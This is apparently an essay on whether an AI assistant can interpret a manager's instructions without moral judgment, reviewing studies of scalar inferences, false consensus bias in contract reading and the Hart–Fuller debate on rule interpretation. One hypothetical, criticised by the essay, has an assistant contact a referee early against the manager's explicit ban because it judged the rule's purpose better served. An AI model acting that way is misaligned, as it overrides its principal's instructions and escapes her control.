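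More context changes how people read a sentence, but it doesn't always make them agree. Orr and colleagues thought that some of their original sentences gave readers too little context, so they rewrote two sets of them. With the new sentences about starting something, the share of readers who inferred that the person had not finished rose from 21% to 86%, so a majority against the inference became a larger majority for it. They also replaced sentences like "The runner participated" with ones like "My cousin participated in the Olympic games". The share who inferred that the person had not won rose from 18% to 46%, which turned a large majority into a nearly even split. Ronai and Xiang (2022) found that a supportive context, or the word "only", made these inferences more frequent and made their rates more similar across word pairs.

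Even the meaning of "some" depends heavily on context. Breheny, Sun and Tian, in *Rates of scalar inferences beyond ‘some’*, describe a study in which Judith Degen (2015) took 1,363 uses of "some" from recorded telephone conversations and asked people to judge paraphrases of them. Around half the time, people did not take the speaker to mean "not all". An assistant that applied a fixed rule for "some" would therefore often be wrong. Competent speakers must share a way of using context to work out what is meant.

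### Different concepts behind the same noun

People can also use a word in the same way while having different ideas of the thing it names. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 Americans online and assigned each one animal or one politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants saw each question twice and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

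Participants repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but two participants picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. People guessing at random would also agree 50% of the time, but they would not repeat their own answers so reliably. The researchers sorted participants into groups with similar answers, using a statistical model that adds a group only if it explains enough of the data to justify the added complexity. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. From these counts, they estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun's meaning. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the numbers of groups were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

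Political views could easily affect judgments about politicians, so the animal results are the better test. They weaken the premise less than "ten to thirty versions" suggests, because Marti and colleagues asked what finches resemble, not which birds are finches. Two people could disagree on every question about whales and penguins and still identify the same birds as finches. The differences would matter more to an assistant asked to "find another Priya", because that depends on which of Priya's qualities make someone similar to her.

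Participants guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or nearly 80%, and their guesses rose only for the most popular answers. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how common one's own view is false consensus bias.

On average, participants guessed that two thirds of people would agree with them, as if their own opinion were the only evidence they had about anyone else's. Suppose someone has no idea how people will answer a question with two options, and treats every share *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Their own answer is then a sample of one. Given that sample, the share of people they should expect to agree with them is the integral of *p*² from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of *p* over the same range, which is 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or 2/3. This guess would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about other people's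 opinions, but most people have had many chances to learn what others think.

### Insurance claims

The same bias can cost people money when they read contracts. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park one story each. In the first story, workers testing sandblasters breathe in contaminated sand and develop silicosis, a lung disease, and the reader must decide whether "pollution" caused the injury. In the second, a ski lodge sets off dynamite, the tremors damage a neighbour's house, and the reader must decide whether "earth movement" caused the damage. For half the readers, a "yes" meant the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant the insurer did not. This made no detectable difference to their answers, so readers do not seem to have been picking the outcome they preferred.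 The researchers then gave the stories to 64 judges at a conference.

The table gives the share of each group that chose each answer. The figure in brackets is the average share of their own group that people who chose that answer expected to agree with them.

| | Yes | No | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Park visitors, pollution** | 45% (61%) | 42% (63%) | 13% (38%) |
| **Park visitors, earth movement** | 40% (67%) | 40% (63%) | 20% (37%) |
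| **Judges, pollution** | 12% (70%) | 61% (69%) | 27% (77%) |
| **Judges, earth movement** | 23% (71%) | 71% (73%) | 6% (79%) |

The park visitors were almost evenly divided, but each side thought it had a comfortable majority. On average, they overestimated agreement by 19 points for the pollution story and by 23 for the other. The judges agreed with each other more, but the four who thought that pollution had caused the silicosis expected about 70% of other judges to agree. Judges also overestimated how many laypeople would agree with them, by 17 and 22 points for the two stories.

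These figures don't measure how often people misread contracts, because Solan and colleagues chose stories on which real courts had already disagreed. In a pilot they also used easy cases, including one where toxic sludge from a uranium mill seeps into a city's drinking water, and 92% of answers were correct.

Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, ran a much larger version with 1,380 participants and 46 sets of stories. Each set had one claim that the researchers thought the policy plainly covered, one that it plainly didn't, and one that could go either way. In one set, Tom's policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the covered case, a strong wind damages his roof. In the case that isn't covered, the wind is just as strong, but Tom damages the roof himself by dropping a toolbox when his phone rings. In the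 doubtful case, the wind drives waves from a lake into his house.

In the doubtful cases, participants overestimated agreement by 15 points on average. Across all the stories, their guesses rose by only about two points for every ten-point rise in real agreement. But the supposedly plain cases are a bigger problem for the premise. When the researchers thought the policy plainly covered the claim, 89% of participants said yes. When they thought it plainly did not, only 72% said no, even after the researchers excluded people who gave unexpected answers to both of their plain cases. Sympathy for the policyholder may explain some of this, since participants seemed reluctant to refuse a claim. Waldon and colleagues also admit that they probably had some false consensus bias themselves when they wrote the stories.

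### Typical cases and odd ones

Solan and colleagues explain the splits by the way people sort things into categories. Everyone agrees that a table is furniture, but some people doubt that a lamp is. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who told 67 people about Moe, who has eaten a cake and denies it. All 67 said that he lied. In another story, a man plans to skip work for a championship game and calls in sick, but his slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning, so what he said was true. Of the 67, 57% said he lied, 31% said he didn't and 12% couldn't decide. A typical lie is false, the speaker knows it is false, and the speaker wants to deceive. People agree that a statement is a lie when it has all three features, and start to disagree when one is missing.

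The same pattern appears with words that, unlike "lie", have no moral charge. James Hampton and his colleagues asked about an animal that starts out as a hummingbird and comes to look and act like a bee. 38% of participants went by how it looked, 28% thought it was still a hummingbird, and for 16% the answer depended on what had caused the change.

If people disagreed only about odd cases, the premise would be safe for most requests. Solan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about contracts because people write them with typical cases in mind. But results from Waldon's group suggest that even experts have trouble telling which cases are odd.

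Speakers also disagree somewhat about typical cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 people adjusted the features of cartoon faces to make them as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in 1,028 of the faces. As expected, they disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or a negative emotion. But when they rated how well "happy" fitted, their ratings varied more for the plainly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. They may have agreed that a face was happy and differed only over how happy it was. For some requests, though, differences of degree are enough to cause trouble. The manager and the assistant might agree on which 30 of the 200 applicants are good and still pick a different five.

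Small differences also add up over a long task, so two people can agree about nearly every word and still end up with different ideas of the whole job. Suppose the assistant has to make 20 judgments about what the manager meant, with a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the judgments are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice, many mistakes would be harmless, and someone who understands the manager well on one point will probably do so on others.

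The even splits over the insurance stories are the strongest evidence against the premise, because everyone had the same text and facts, and no moral dispute was obviously involved. They show that competent speakers sometimes have no common reading. The results on scalar inferences and the plain insurance cases fit the premise better, since most people agreed most of the time. False consensus bias is compatible with the premise, but it undermines one common reason for believing it. A manager's sincere confidence that everyone knows what she meant, for example, is poor evidence that they do.

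### Ordinary meaning as a measurable fact

A defender of the convention reply could accept that speakers won't all agree and hold that words mean what most competent speakers would take them to mean. Lawyers call this ordinary meaning. Tobia, in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), points out that many lawyers and judges treat it as a matter of fact, because they want to know how people would understand a text, not how they should. That suits the convention reply, since a reader could find the meaning by measurement, without making a moral judgment.

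Courts have usually relied on dictionaries, and some now search large collections of text to see how people use a phrase. In 2019, the Idaho Supreme Court noted that 88.4% of the examples in one search for "disturbing the peace" concerned public, external peace. Tobia compared both methods with people's judgments and found that neither matched them reliably, and that the two often gave very different answers. Dictionary definitions tended to favour broad readings, while data on common usage favoured typical examples. Some advocates of text searches infer that if a use never appears in the collection, it is not part of the word's ordinary meaning. Tobia calls this the Nonappearance Fallacy, because people understand words to cover many things that nobody has written about.

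Asking people directly avoids that problem. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues propose that courts survey consumers like those who signed a contract, adopt the reading that a clear majority prefers, and treat the term as ambiguous if there is no clear majority. Under that rule, "pollution" in the silicosis story would be ambiguous, because the park visitors split 45% to 42%. American courts generally interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, so the insurer would pay. The survey can show that people have no common reading, but to justify making the insurer pay, courts also need a view about how to treat the side that wrote the contract. An assistant that finds the manager's words evenly balanced between two readings likewise needs some other basis for choosing, unless it can ask what was meant.

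Surveys can also test the principles that people use to interpret whole sentences. Judges rely on dozens of these principles, which they call canons. In 1931 the US Supreme Court decided that an airplane was not a "vehicle" under a law against transporting stolen vehicles. The law listed cars, trucks, motor wagons, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle that did not run on rails. One canon supports this decision, because it limits a general term at the end of a list to things like those before it.

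Tobia, Slocum and Nourse recruited 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to see which canons match the way people read rules. Many canons matched, but not all. People also followed principles that courts had not yet recognised as canons, including one that limits words like "all" and "every" to the relevant things. For example, if the manager says "reply to all applicants", she means only the applicants for this job.

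Tobia and colleagues also found that people tend not to take rules literally. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because it suggests that people with no legal training share principles for interpreting language, including when to depart from its literal meaning. The finding is compatible with the splits over "pollution", since two people can follow the same principles and still disagree about a particular case.

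### Other communities and other kinds of conversation

Most of these studies recruited speakers of English in the United States, so they probably understate how much people differ elsewhere. In *The Universality of Conversational Postulates* (1976), the anthropologist Elinor Keenan described a village in Madagascar where people often withheld information that others wanted. If someone there asks where your mother is, you might answer that she is either at home or at the market. A British listener would infer that you don't know which, because otherwise you would have said. Keenan found that villagers did not usually draw that inference. People withheld information because news was scarce and gave its owner some prestige, and because they were wary of being blamed for the consequences of what they said.

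Keenan took this as evidence against treating Grice's maxims as universal expectations. A defender of Grice could reply that the villagers reasoned like anyone else but started from different assumptions about how much people are willing to tell. Under either explanation, the assistant may understand both customs perfectly and still misread the speaker if it can't tell which one the speaker is following.

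Requests vary in a similar way. In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and their colleagues asked students in several countries to complete short written dialogues that called for a request. Argentinian Spanish speakers made about 40% of their requests directly, as in "Clean up the kitchen", while Australian English speakers did so about 10% of the time. But in every language they compared, the most common choice was a conventional indirect request such as "Could you clean up the kitchen?" People therefore had much the same options but differed in how often they used each. Whether a blunt order is a sign of annoyance may depend on which manager gives it.

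The meanings of individual words vary too. *Centroid analysis* summarises a comparison of 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, which found that meanings differed between languages distant in geography, history and culture. It also describes a study of 500 Reddit users whose word meanings differed from person to person, and even for the same person when the topic changed.

That last result fits with *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, in which the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2023) argue that good conversation follows different ideals in different areas of life. In their view, scientists should aim at knowledge and support what they say with evidence. Citizens discussing politics also need civility and tolerance, because they have to live together despite their differences. Storytellers have more freedom, and the maxim of truthfulness doesn't bind novelists. Kasirzadeh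 and Gabriel conclude that no single standard can define good speech for a language model.

The convention reply can accept most of this. The same person can move from a laboratory meeting to a bedtime story without confusion, so people evidently share some sense of which ideal applies. It is harder to tell which one applies when an activity fits more than one kind. If a manager asks for "the story of our founder" for the company website, she could want an accurate history or a flattering tale, and whether the assistant should mention the founder's bankruptcy depends on which she wants. The political ideal is also more than a custom of conversation, since people who refuse to be civil to certain opponents often refuse on moral grounds.

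### Repairing misunderstandings

Defenders of the premise can point out that people get by very well without perfect agreement because misunderstandings are usually easy to fix. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) studied informal conversation in 12 languages and found that someone asked for a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average, with a word like "Huh?" or a question like "Who?". The fix usually takes a few seconds. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that people may not even need to have the same concepts, as long as they can coordinate what they do. If the assistant sends the manager a draft shortlist on Wednesday, they can sort out most differences over what "good" means by Friday.

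This is a good reply, and it allows a weaker premise, that speakers agree closely enough for conversation to correct the rest. But someone has to notice a misunderstanding before it can be corrected, and false consensus bias makes that less likely. People say "Huh?" when they can't make sense of what they heard, but a listener whose mistaken interpretation makes sense to them has no reason to ask.

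Solan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an 1864 English case about a contract for cotton to be shipped from Bombay on the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed in 1863, one in October and one in December, and the buyer and seller each had a different one in mind. Once the facts came out, everybody could see the ambiguity. But with "pollution", each side may go on thinking that the word is clear and that the other side is being unreasonable. Warning people about the bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues cite an experiment by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement in which participants who had been told about false consensus bias still showed it.

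An assistant can make up for some of this by asking more often than feels necessary, or by showing its work before anything irreversible happens. It also has an advantage over a court, which must choose between two parties with equal claims to say what their contract meant. A manager has special authority over what she meant by her own request, so once she answers the assistant's question, it no longer matters how other people would have read it. But if she had never thought about the case, she has no earlier meaning to report, and her answer is a new decision.

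## Whether applying a rule takes moral judgment

Legislators also fail to foresee some cases, and judges can rarely ask them what they meant. Legal philosophers have therefore argued for decades about what the reader of a rule relies on when its author can't explain it. That debate is a good test of the convention reply's third premise, that interpretive norms are morally neutral.

The most famous exchange concerns an imaginary rule against taking vehicles into a public park. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) uses this example to argue that people can apply a rule to its plain cases without making moral judgments. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), a reply in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that nobody can apply even a plain rule without knowing what it is for.

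### Core and margin

H. L. A. Hart was defending legal positivism, the view that what the law is and what it morally ought to be are separate questions. Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that Hart needed an example in which somebody plainly applies the law without drawing on morality. A ban on vehicles suited him because its words seem morally neutral.

Hart argued that if people are to regulate behaviour with general words, those words need some standard instances that nobody doubts. A car is a standard instance of a vehicle, so a rule against vehicles in a park keeps cars out. Hart called such cases the core of settled meaning. Around the core is what he called the penumbra, made up of things that resemble a car in some ways but not others, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Logic can show that the rule bans toy cars if they are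 vehicles, but not whether they are vehicles. Someone has to decide that, and a sensible judge will do so by considering what the rule ought to achieve.

Hart criticized judges who pretend they have no choice in how to apply a rule. Given a rule that bans vehicles from a park, such a judge might notice that cars travel on land, can carry a person and propel themselves, and then count something as a vehicle only if it has all three features, in every context. That judge would ban electric toy cars and allow bicycles, regardless of the consequences for people in the park.

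Judges can decide doubtful cases by asking what a rule ought to achieve without making a moral judgment. Hart pointed out that "ought" implies only some standard, which need not be a moral one. A poisoner whose victim survives may think, "I ought to have given her a second dose." Nazi courts sentenced people for criticising the regime, and a judge could have chosen whatever sentence would best terrorise the public and keep the prisoner's family submissive. He would have been deciding intelligently and purposefully, with no regard for what was right. By the same reasoning, an assistant could resolve doubtful cases by the manager's aims without having any moral opinion of its own.

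Hart also thought that the American legal realists, who stressed how uncertain law is, had spent too much time on appeals. People seldom go to court over plain cases. Schauer describes a driver who arrives at the park for a family picnic, sees the sign and turns around, so his case never appears in a law report. Discussions of instructions may well have the same bias, since people rarely write papers about requests that an assistant simply carried out.

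Drafters can reduce the number of unclear cases but can't eliminate them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that even a precise term may become vague when an unforeseen case arises. His contemporary J. L. Austin imagined a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

Some rules also seem to have only marginal cases. Schauer mentions the US Constitution's ban on "unreasonable" searches, the "best interests" of a child in custody cases, and a Montana law that required only that people drive at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed. He thinks Hart and Fuller would have agreed that judges can't apply such rules from the words alone. "Keep it fair" looks more like these rules than like "no vehicles", so even if Hart is entirely right about the park rule, his view gives the convention reply little support when an instruction uses evaluative words.

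### The truck and the sleeping passenger

Lon Fuller thought Hart had misunderstood why plain cases are plain. A reader can exclude a noisy car without asking what the rule is for, but only because the answer would make no difference. The car has to stay out whether the authorities wanted quiet or wanted to protect pedestrians.

He then described cases in which the purpose does make a difference. In one, some patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, but other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles. A truck is about as standard a vehicle as a car, yet it's far from obvious that the rule should exclude this one.

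In another of Fuller's examples, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger had slept, but Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the man with the blanket, release the passenger and remain faithful to the law.

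Fuller also gave his readers an unfinished sentence, "All improvements must be promptly reported to …". "Improvements" probably means gains in patients' health if the sentence ends with "the head nurse", and buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". Fuller thought we work this out by asking what such a rule could be for, and that we do the same with every rule but don't notice when the answer is easy.

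Schauer thinks Fuller found a real problem but explained it badly. If "vehicle" had no meaning until someone supplied a purpose, nothing about the truck would be puzzling. Nobody would cite the ban if the patriots wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, because poppies, unlike a truck, are not vehicles. The example works only because the word already has a meaning, which it gets from the conventions of English speakers in general. Those conventions also explain how Schauer could learn more from a first reading of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, about which he knows nothing, than from a French statute on free expression, a subject he knows well.

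Schauer also thinks "vehicle" was an unfortunate choice of word. Some people would say that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle because it can't go anywhere, so the rule's words don't conflict with its purpose. Schauer finds this reading just about defensible, although people do speak of disabled vehicles. The station is a better example because sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was in it, so the rule's words clearly cover him.

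These criticisms don't refute Fuller's example of the unfinished sentence, since "improvement" does need a context. But readers supply that context mostly from what they know about hospitals and town planning. A reader who assumes the head nurse is interested in patients has not made a moral judgment.

### Purpose without moral judgment

Even if Fuller was right that readers always need to know a rule's purpose, it doesn't follow that they need moral judgment, because a purpose can be a fact about the author. Fuller wrote that readers must know what the drafters "thought 'ought to be'", and one can know what people thought without agreeing with them. He imagined the station rule as a measure against homeless people who kept weary passengers off the benches. A judge who finds that purpose cruel can still see that the man with the blanket is the sort of person the drafters had in mind. She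 might sympathise more with him than with the passenger, but she would have to put that aside to read the rule as Fuller suggests.

This is probably the best reply a defender of the third premise can make to Fuller, but it requires an author with a purpose to discover. According to Schauer, Fuller usually meant the purpose that a reasonable person would see a presumably reasonable law as serving, not the drafters' actual thoughts. A reader deciding what counts as reasonable uses her own values, at least when reasonable people disagree.

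The truck can stay on its pedestal if the council banned vehicles to protect walkers, but it has to go if the council wanted the park to look like countryside. The council's minutes might settle the question. But if half the councillors voted for safety and half for scenery, the ban has no single purpose that a historian could report, and a judge who picks one is partly deciding what the park should be like.

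A purpose can also be so general that it will justify almost anything. Fuller gave an example against his own position. A statute forbids the sale of absinthe to promote health, and a judge who believes absinthe is very good for people concludes that the statute requires everyone to sell and drink it. Fuller answered that a statute has a structure, formed by its own provisions and its relations to other rules, and that judges may be creative within that structure but not beyond it. He admitted that the limits of this structure are also sometimes unclear.

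He also worried about enforcing rules by their purpose. His example is a man without religious beliefs in a devoutly Protestant town, where one law forbids golf on Sundays. The man finds this law annoying, as he would a power failure that stopped the streetcar to the course. If another law made him kneel and pray in church, he would feel it as an affront to his integrity. Both laws may share the purpose of filling the churches. An official who enforced the golf law by its purpose rather than its letter might start treating it like the law about prayer. The letter therefore also protects people from those who would pursue a rule's purpose too eagerly.

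### Choosing between letter and purpose

Even a reader who is sure of both the letter and the purpose has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had killed. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the words of the statute gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. In a later case, Congress had required people to file certain claims "prior to December 31". It had pretty obviously meant to include the 31st, but the US Supreme Court enforced the words.

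Schauer doesn't think that the nature of language or of law determines which court was right. Following the letter of a rule sometimes has bad results, but a society may accept them to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules to fit their own, possibly mistaken, views of what is best. Other societies may prefer to trust their judges. In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could fix the core of a rule by its purpose or by its authors' intentions, in which case the truck might be allowed in. Fuller's remaining claim was that law must work this way everywhere, which American practice doesn't support, since it includes decisions of both kinds.

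The reasons for preferring a rule's letter or its purpose are at least partly moral. Hart noted that a judge may give a criminal statute the meaning an ordinary person would see in it because this is fairer to the accused, and he called that a social policy. But someone who applies a method need not have weighed the reasons for adopting it. A clerk can reject a claim that arrives on December 31 just by checking the date. Schauer suggests that the best legal system might be one in which judges don't always aim for the best outcome, just as some people think justice is best served if lawyers fight for their clients and leave justice to the court.

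The third premise is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about applying interpretive norms than as a claim about choosing them. A company that trains its AI assistant to follow either the letter or the purpose of a request has made that choice for the assistant. The relocation objection still has some force, because the moral question has moved from the assistant to whoever decided how it should read requests.

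### Dworkin on courtesy

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that the method of interpretation could not be neatly separated from its justification. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that to interpret a social practice is to show it in its best light. An interpretation has to fit most of what people do, or it would be an invention. Among those that fit, the right one gives the practice the most attractive justification, so an interpreter has to decide which justifications are attractive.

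His main example is an invented community with rules of courtesy, one of which requires peasants to take off their hats to nobles. At first, people follow the rules without asking why. Then they come to assume that courtesy has a point, perhaps showing respect to those who deserve it, and that what courtesy requires depends on that point. Someone argues that birth is no reason for respect and that people should defer to the old, or to those who have done something worthwhile. If the argument persuades enough people, the practice changes, and the next generation interprets the new version.

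Suppose a peasant keeps his hat on and says that true courtesy doesn't require him to remove it. He knows what his neighbours do but thinks they have misunderstood courtesy, so a survey of their habits couldn't refute him. Dworkin held that disputes about law are often like this. On his view, the judges in *Riggs* were arguing about what the law was, not whether to obey it, and neither side could answer that question without a view of what makes law worth having.

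The example damages the convention reply because courtesy starts out as the kind of norm the reply relies on. Before the dispute, an assistant that had learned the community's manners could have followed them neutrally. Once the dispute begins, it can still report that some people take off their hats to nobles and others refuse, but when it greets a noble it has to do one or the other.

Still, many conventions never become disputed in this way. Nobody debates the deeper purpose of "by Friday", because its only purpose is for people to read it the same way. Dworkin's account fits practices that people value for more than coordination, so it applies very well to fairness in hiring but hardly at all to the meaning of "vehicle".

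### Methods of reading as rules

Baude and Sachs (2017), in *The Law of Interpretation*, offer a way to resist Dworkin. They accept that language often fails to determine what a legal text requires. They think it useless, for example, to ask which of the two ships called *Peerless* the contract really meant. But they argue that judges needn't fall back on their own values, because the law includes rules for reading. Under American contract law, courts ask whether either party had reason to know what the other had in mind, and hold that knowledge against them. If a contract of sale leaves out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but it may treat a missing quantity as zero, even though the parties can't have wanted that.

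Such rules rest on moral and practical reasons, as all law does. Early American courts read deeds to land strictly, on the assumption that people had taken legal advice, but were more forgiving with wills, because people often made them without a lawyer when they were close to death. Once a court had adopted the rule, a judge could apply it without assessing each dying person's circumstances. Baude and Sachs compare this with a judge in a drugs case, who asks what the law forbids and doesn't reconsider whether drugs should be illegal. In their view, one of law's main functions is "to replace real answers with fake ones", because people persistently disagree about the real ones and still have to live together.

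Baude and Sachs don't claim that readers need no knowledge of values. If a committee refuses a group a parade permit "because they feared violence", we take "they" to be the committee, but if the reason is that "they advocated violence", we take it to be the group. The grammar is the same in both cases, so we rely on what we know about committees and parades. Judges likewise need to know what people care about. Baude and Sachs call these judgments about norms, particularly other people's norms, and distinguish them from working out for oneself what ought to be done. The third premise depends on this distinction.

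The obvious difficulty is that judges disagree about method. For instance, US Supreme Court justices have repeatedly disagreed about whether they may use the record of a law's passage through Congress to resolve an ambiguity against a criminal defendant. The record may show what the legislators meant, but an ordinary person reading the statute might have no reasonable way of knowing that. Charles Barzun, a legal scholar, objects that a theory like Hart's, which bases law on what people in a society accept, needs near-consensus. If he is right, no controversial method of interpretation can be part of the law on that basis.

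### Who has to agree, and on what

Baude and Sachs (2019), in *Grounding Originalism*, answer that people must share the ultimate criteria by which they identify law, but not every rule that follows from them. When Congress set up a civil government in Alaska in 1884, it gave the territory the general laws of Oregon. Hardly anyone in Alaska can have known what these laws required, since the responsible committee hadn't studied them with any care and the US Attorney General had trouble finding copies to send to officials there. They were still the law, because people accepted that Congress could make law for Alaska. Similarly, two judges may disagree about a method of interpretation even when criteria they both accept show that one of them is right.

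Many of Hart's readers think that only judges' and other officials' acceptance of the rules counts. Baude and Sachs (2022), in *The Official Story of the Law*, include everyone who treats the rules as a shared standard, such as lawyers and people buying houses. They imagine a country whose baseball umpires secretly follow a conspiracy's orders while pretending to apply the normal rules. Most of us would say that the umpires were subverting baseball, not that the orders had become its rules. The players' understanding of the game counts too. Ordinary people can also defer to experts on details, much as they talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart.

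People also don't have to believe in the rules to accept them. A card player with an ace up his sleeve accepts the rules of poker in the relevant sense, since he relies on them to win and will publicly criticise anyone else he catches cheating. An official could accept a method of interpretation just as insincerely.

These answers deal well with the objection that disagreement alone disproves a shared rule, since two accountants can disagree about a total while accepting the same rules of arithmetic. But the answers work only if the shared criteria can settle the dispute. Baude and Sachs believe that American criteria favour a form of originalism, on which the law of the country's founding still governs except where people have lawfully changed it. Critics including Segall (2019), in *Originalism Off the Ground*, criticise that claim, and Baude and Sachs describe much of the dispute as simply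 empirical.

Greenberg (2017) argues in *What Makes a Method of Legal Interpretation Correct?* that rules of interpretation depend on what makes something law, and theories such as Hart's and Dworkin's explain that very differently. Baude and Sachs reply that chemists made progress while they were still wrong about phlogiston, so lawyers can study rules of interpretation without first settling what law is. That seems reasonable for most cases, but less so for one like the criminal defendant's, where people also disagree about whether it would be fair to punish her under a meaning she couldn't have found. If the accepted criteria don't cover that question, the judge has no agreed premise from which to derive an answer.

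Baude and Sachs admit that some uncertainty will remain, and point out that law also has rules for ending disputes. Courts read a doubtful contract against one side, for example, and five justices outvote four. Everyone else can accept the result of a vote without taking a moral position, but majority rule doesn't help the justices decide how to vote.

### From statutes to a manager's request

Most of these difficulties shrink when one living person gives an instruction to one reader. The manager's purpose is a fact about her, and the assistant can usually ask her what it is. Dworkin treated conversation differently from courtesy and law because a listener tries to work out what a particular speaker meant. He also suggested that listeners make the best of what they hear, but the best reading of a remark is normally the one that makes the most sense of the speaker, rather than the most morally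 admirable one.

In an example from Baude and Sachs, someone shopping from a spouse's list who knows that "cherries" means cherry tomatoes should buy tomatoes. An official checking the word "cherries" on a food label must ignore what the manufacturer privately meant and ask what buyers will think. The assistant is like the shopper, because it is trying to work out what the manager meant. It therefore has little use for artificial rules like the one that sets a missing quantity at zero, which courts use to reach a decision when the parties' meaning doesn't settle the case.

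Hart's point about the poisoner applies to assistants with little change. An assistant can understand a poisoner's request for a second dose, and can even infer details the poisoner left out. It should refuse, and refusing takes moral judgment, but that judgment is about whether to help and comes after the assistant has understood the request.

The letter of an instruction also keeps some importance. Suppose the manager forbids the assistant to contact referees before Friday, because she wants to spare applicants trouble with their current employers. The assistant calculates that an early reference would do one applicant more good than harm, and calls his boss on Wednesday. Like the judge who made absinthe compulsory, it has used the rule's purpose to override its wording. If it thinks the ban is defeating its own purpose, it should tell her so and wait, partly because she may have had reasons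 she didn't mention.

Sometimes the assistant can't ask, perhaps because the manager is on a flight and the shortlist is due. It has to predict what she would choose, and it can do this without judging her aims as long as they are clear. If her aims conflict, or she has none that bear on the choice, the assistant has to go by what a reasonable manager would want. It is then in much the same position as Fuller's judge, though it can make a choice that is easy to reverse.

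Requests also become more like statutes when they have several authors or readers. A hiring policy that a committee drafted years ago may have no single purpose, and its authors may have left the company. A job advertisement may have one author but hundreds of readers who rely on it. Suppose the manager's advertisement invites applications "by Friday", and she tells the assistant that she meant Thursday night. That settles what she meant, but an applicant who applied on Friday morning had good reason to read the words differently, and whether he should lose his chance because of it is a question of fairness.

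## Experiments on whether moral views change how people read

Baude and Sachs distinguish knowing what other people value from deciding for oneself what ought to be done. The third premise depends on readers being able to keep these apart, and whether they can is partly a psychological question. Researchers have tested it by giving people the same text and facts, then checking whether those who want different outcomes also interpret the words differently.

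Moral views often change how people read, even when researchers tell them to put their wishes aside. But the effect is considerably smaller under some instructions, and some experiments that seem to show it measured something other than reading.

### Trading a gun for cocaine

A US federal law lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. A drug dealer offered his gun to an undercover police officer in exchange for cocaine. The dealer never brandished the gun or threatened anyone with it, but in 1993 the US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that he had used it.

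Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, put this case and several others to more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. Students read the law, the facts and each side's interpretation. They answered one question about who should win as a matter of policy, setting the text aside, and another about the text's meaning, for which they were told to set their policy preference aside. For the question about meaning, some students judged which side's reading better fitted the ordinary meaning of the text, others which better fitted what the drafters intended, and others which reading ordinary readers of English would choose.

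Answers about meaning ran from 1 (the defendant's reading) to 4 (the government's), so 2.5 is the midpoint. Preferences, *p*, ran from 1 (strongly wanted the dealer to win) to 4 (strongly wanted the government to win). For students asked about ordinary meaning, the best-fitting line is 1.51 + 0.38*p*. A student who strongly favoured the dealer would therefore answer about 1.9 on average, and one who strongly favoured the government about 3.0. The same calculation for the other versions of the question gives the rest of the table.

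| Question about the gun case | Strongly favours the dealer | Strongly favours the government |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary meaning** | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| **Drafters' intent** | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| **Ordinary readers** | 2.1 | 2.3 |

On the questions about ordinary meaning and drafters' intent, the two camps fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. On the question about ordinary readers, both leaned towards the dealer's reading, and the remaining difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

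Another case concerned the word "knowingly". A man had sold a pornographic video with a performer under 18 and said he hadn't known her age, and the students had to decide whether the law required him to know it. Of those who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. But similar shares of the two groups, 37% and 40% respectively, thought ordinary readers would prefer the government's reading.

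Across the four cases that Farnsworth and colleagues report in detail, a one-step change in preference was associated with a change of about 0.53 in answers about ordinary meaning, 0.48 in answers about drafters' intent and 0.21 in answers about ordinary readers. The link between preference and reading was therefore roughly 60% weaker when the question was about ordinary readers than when it was about ordinary meaning.

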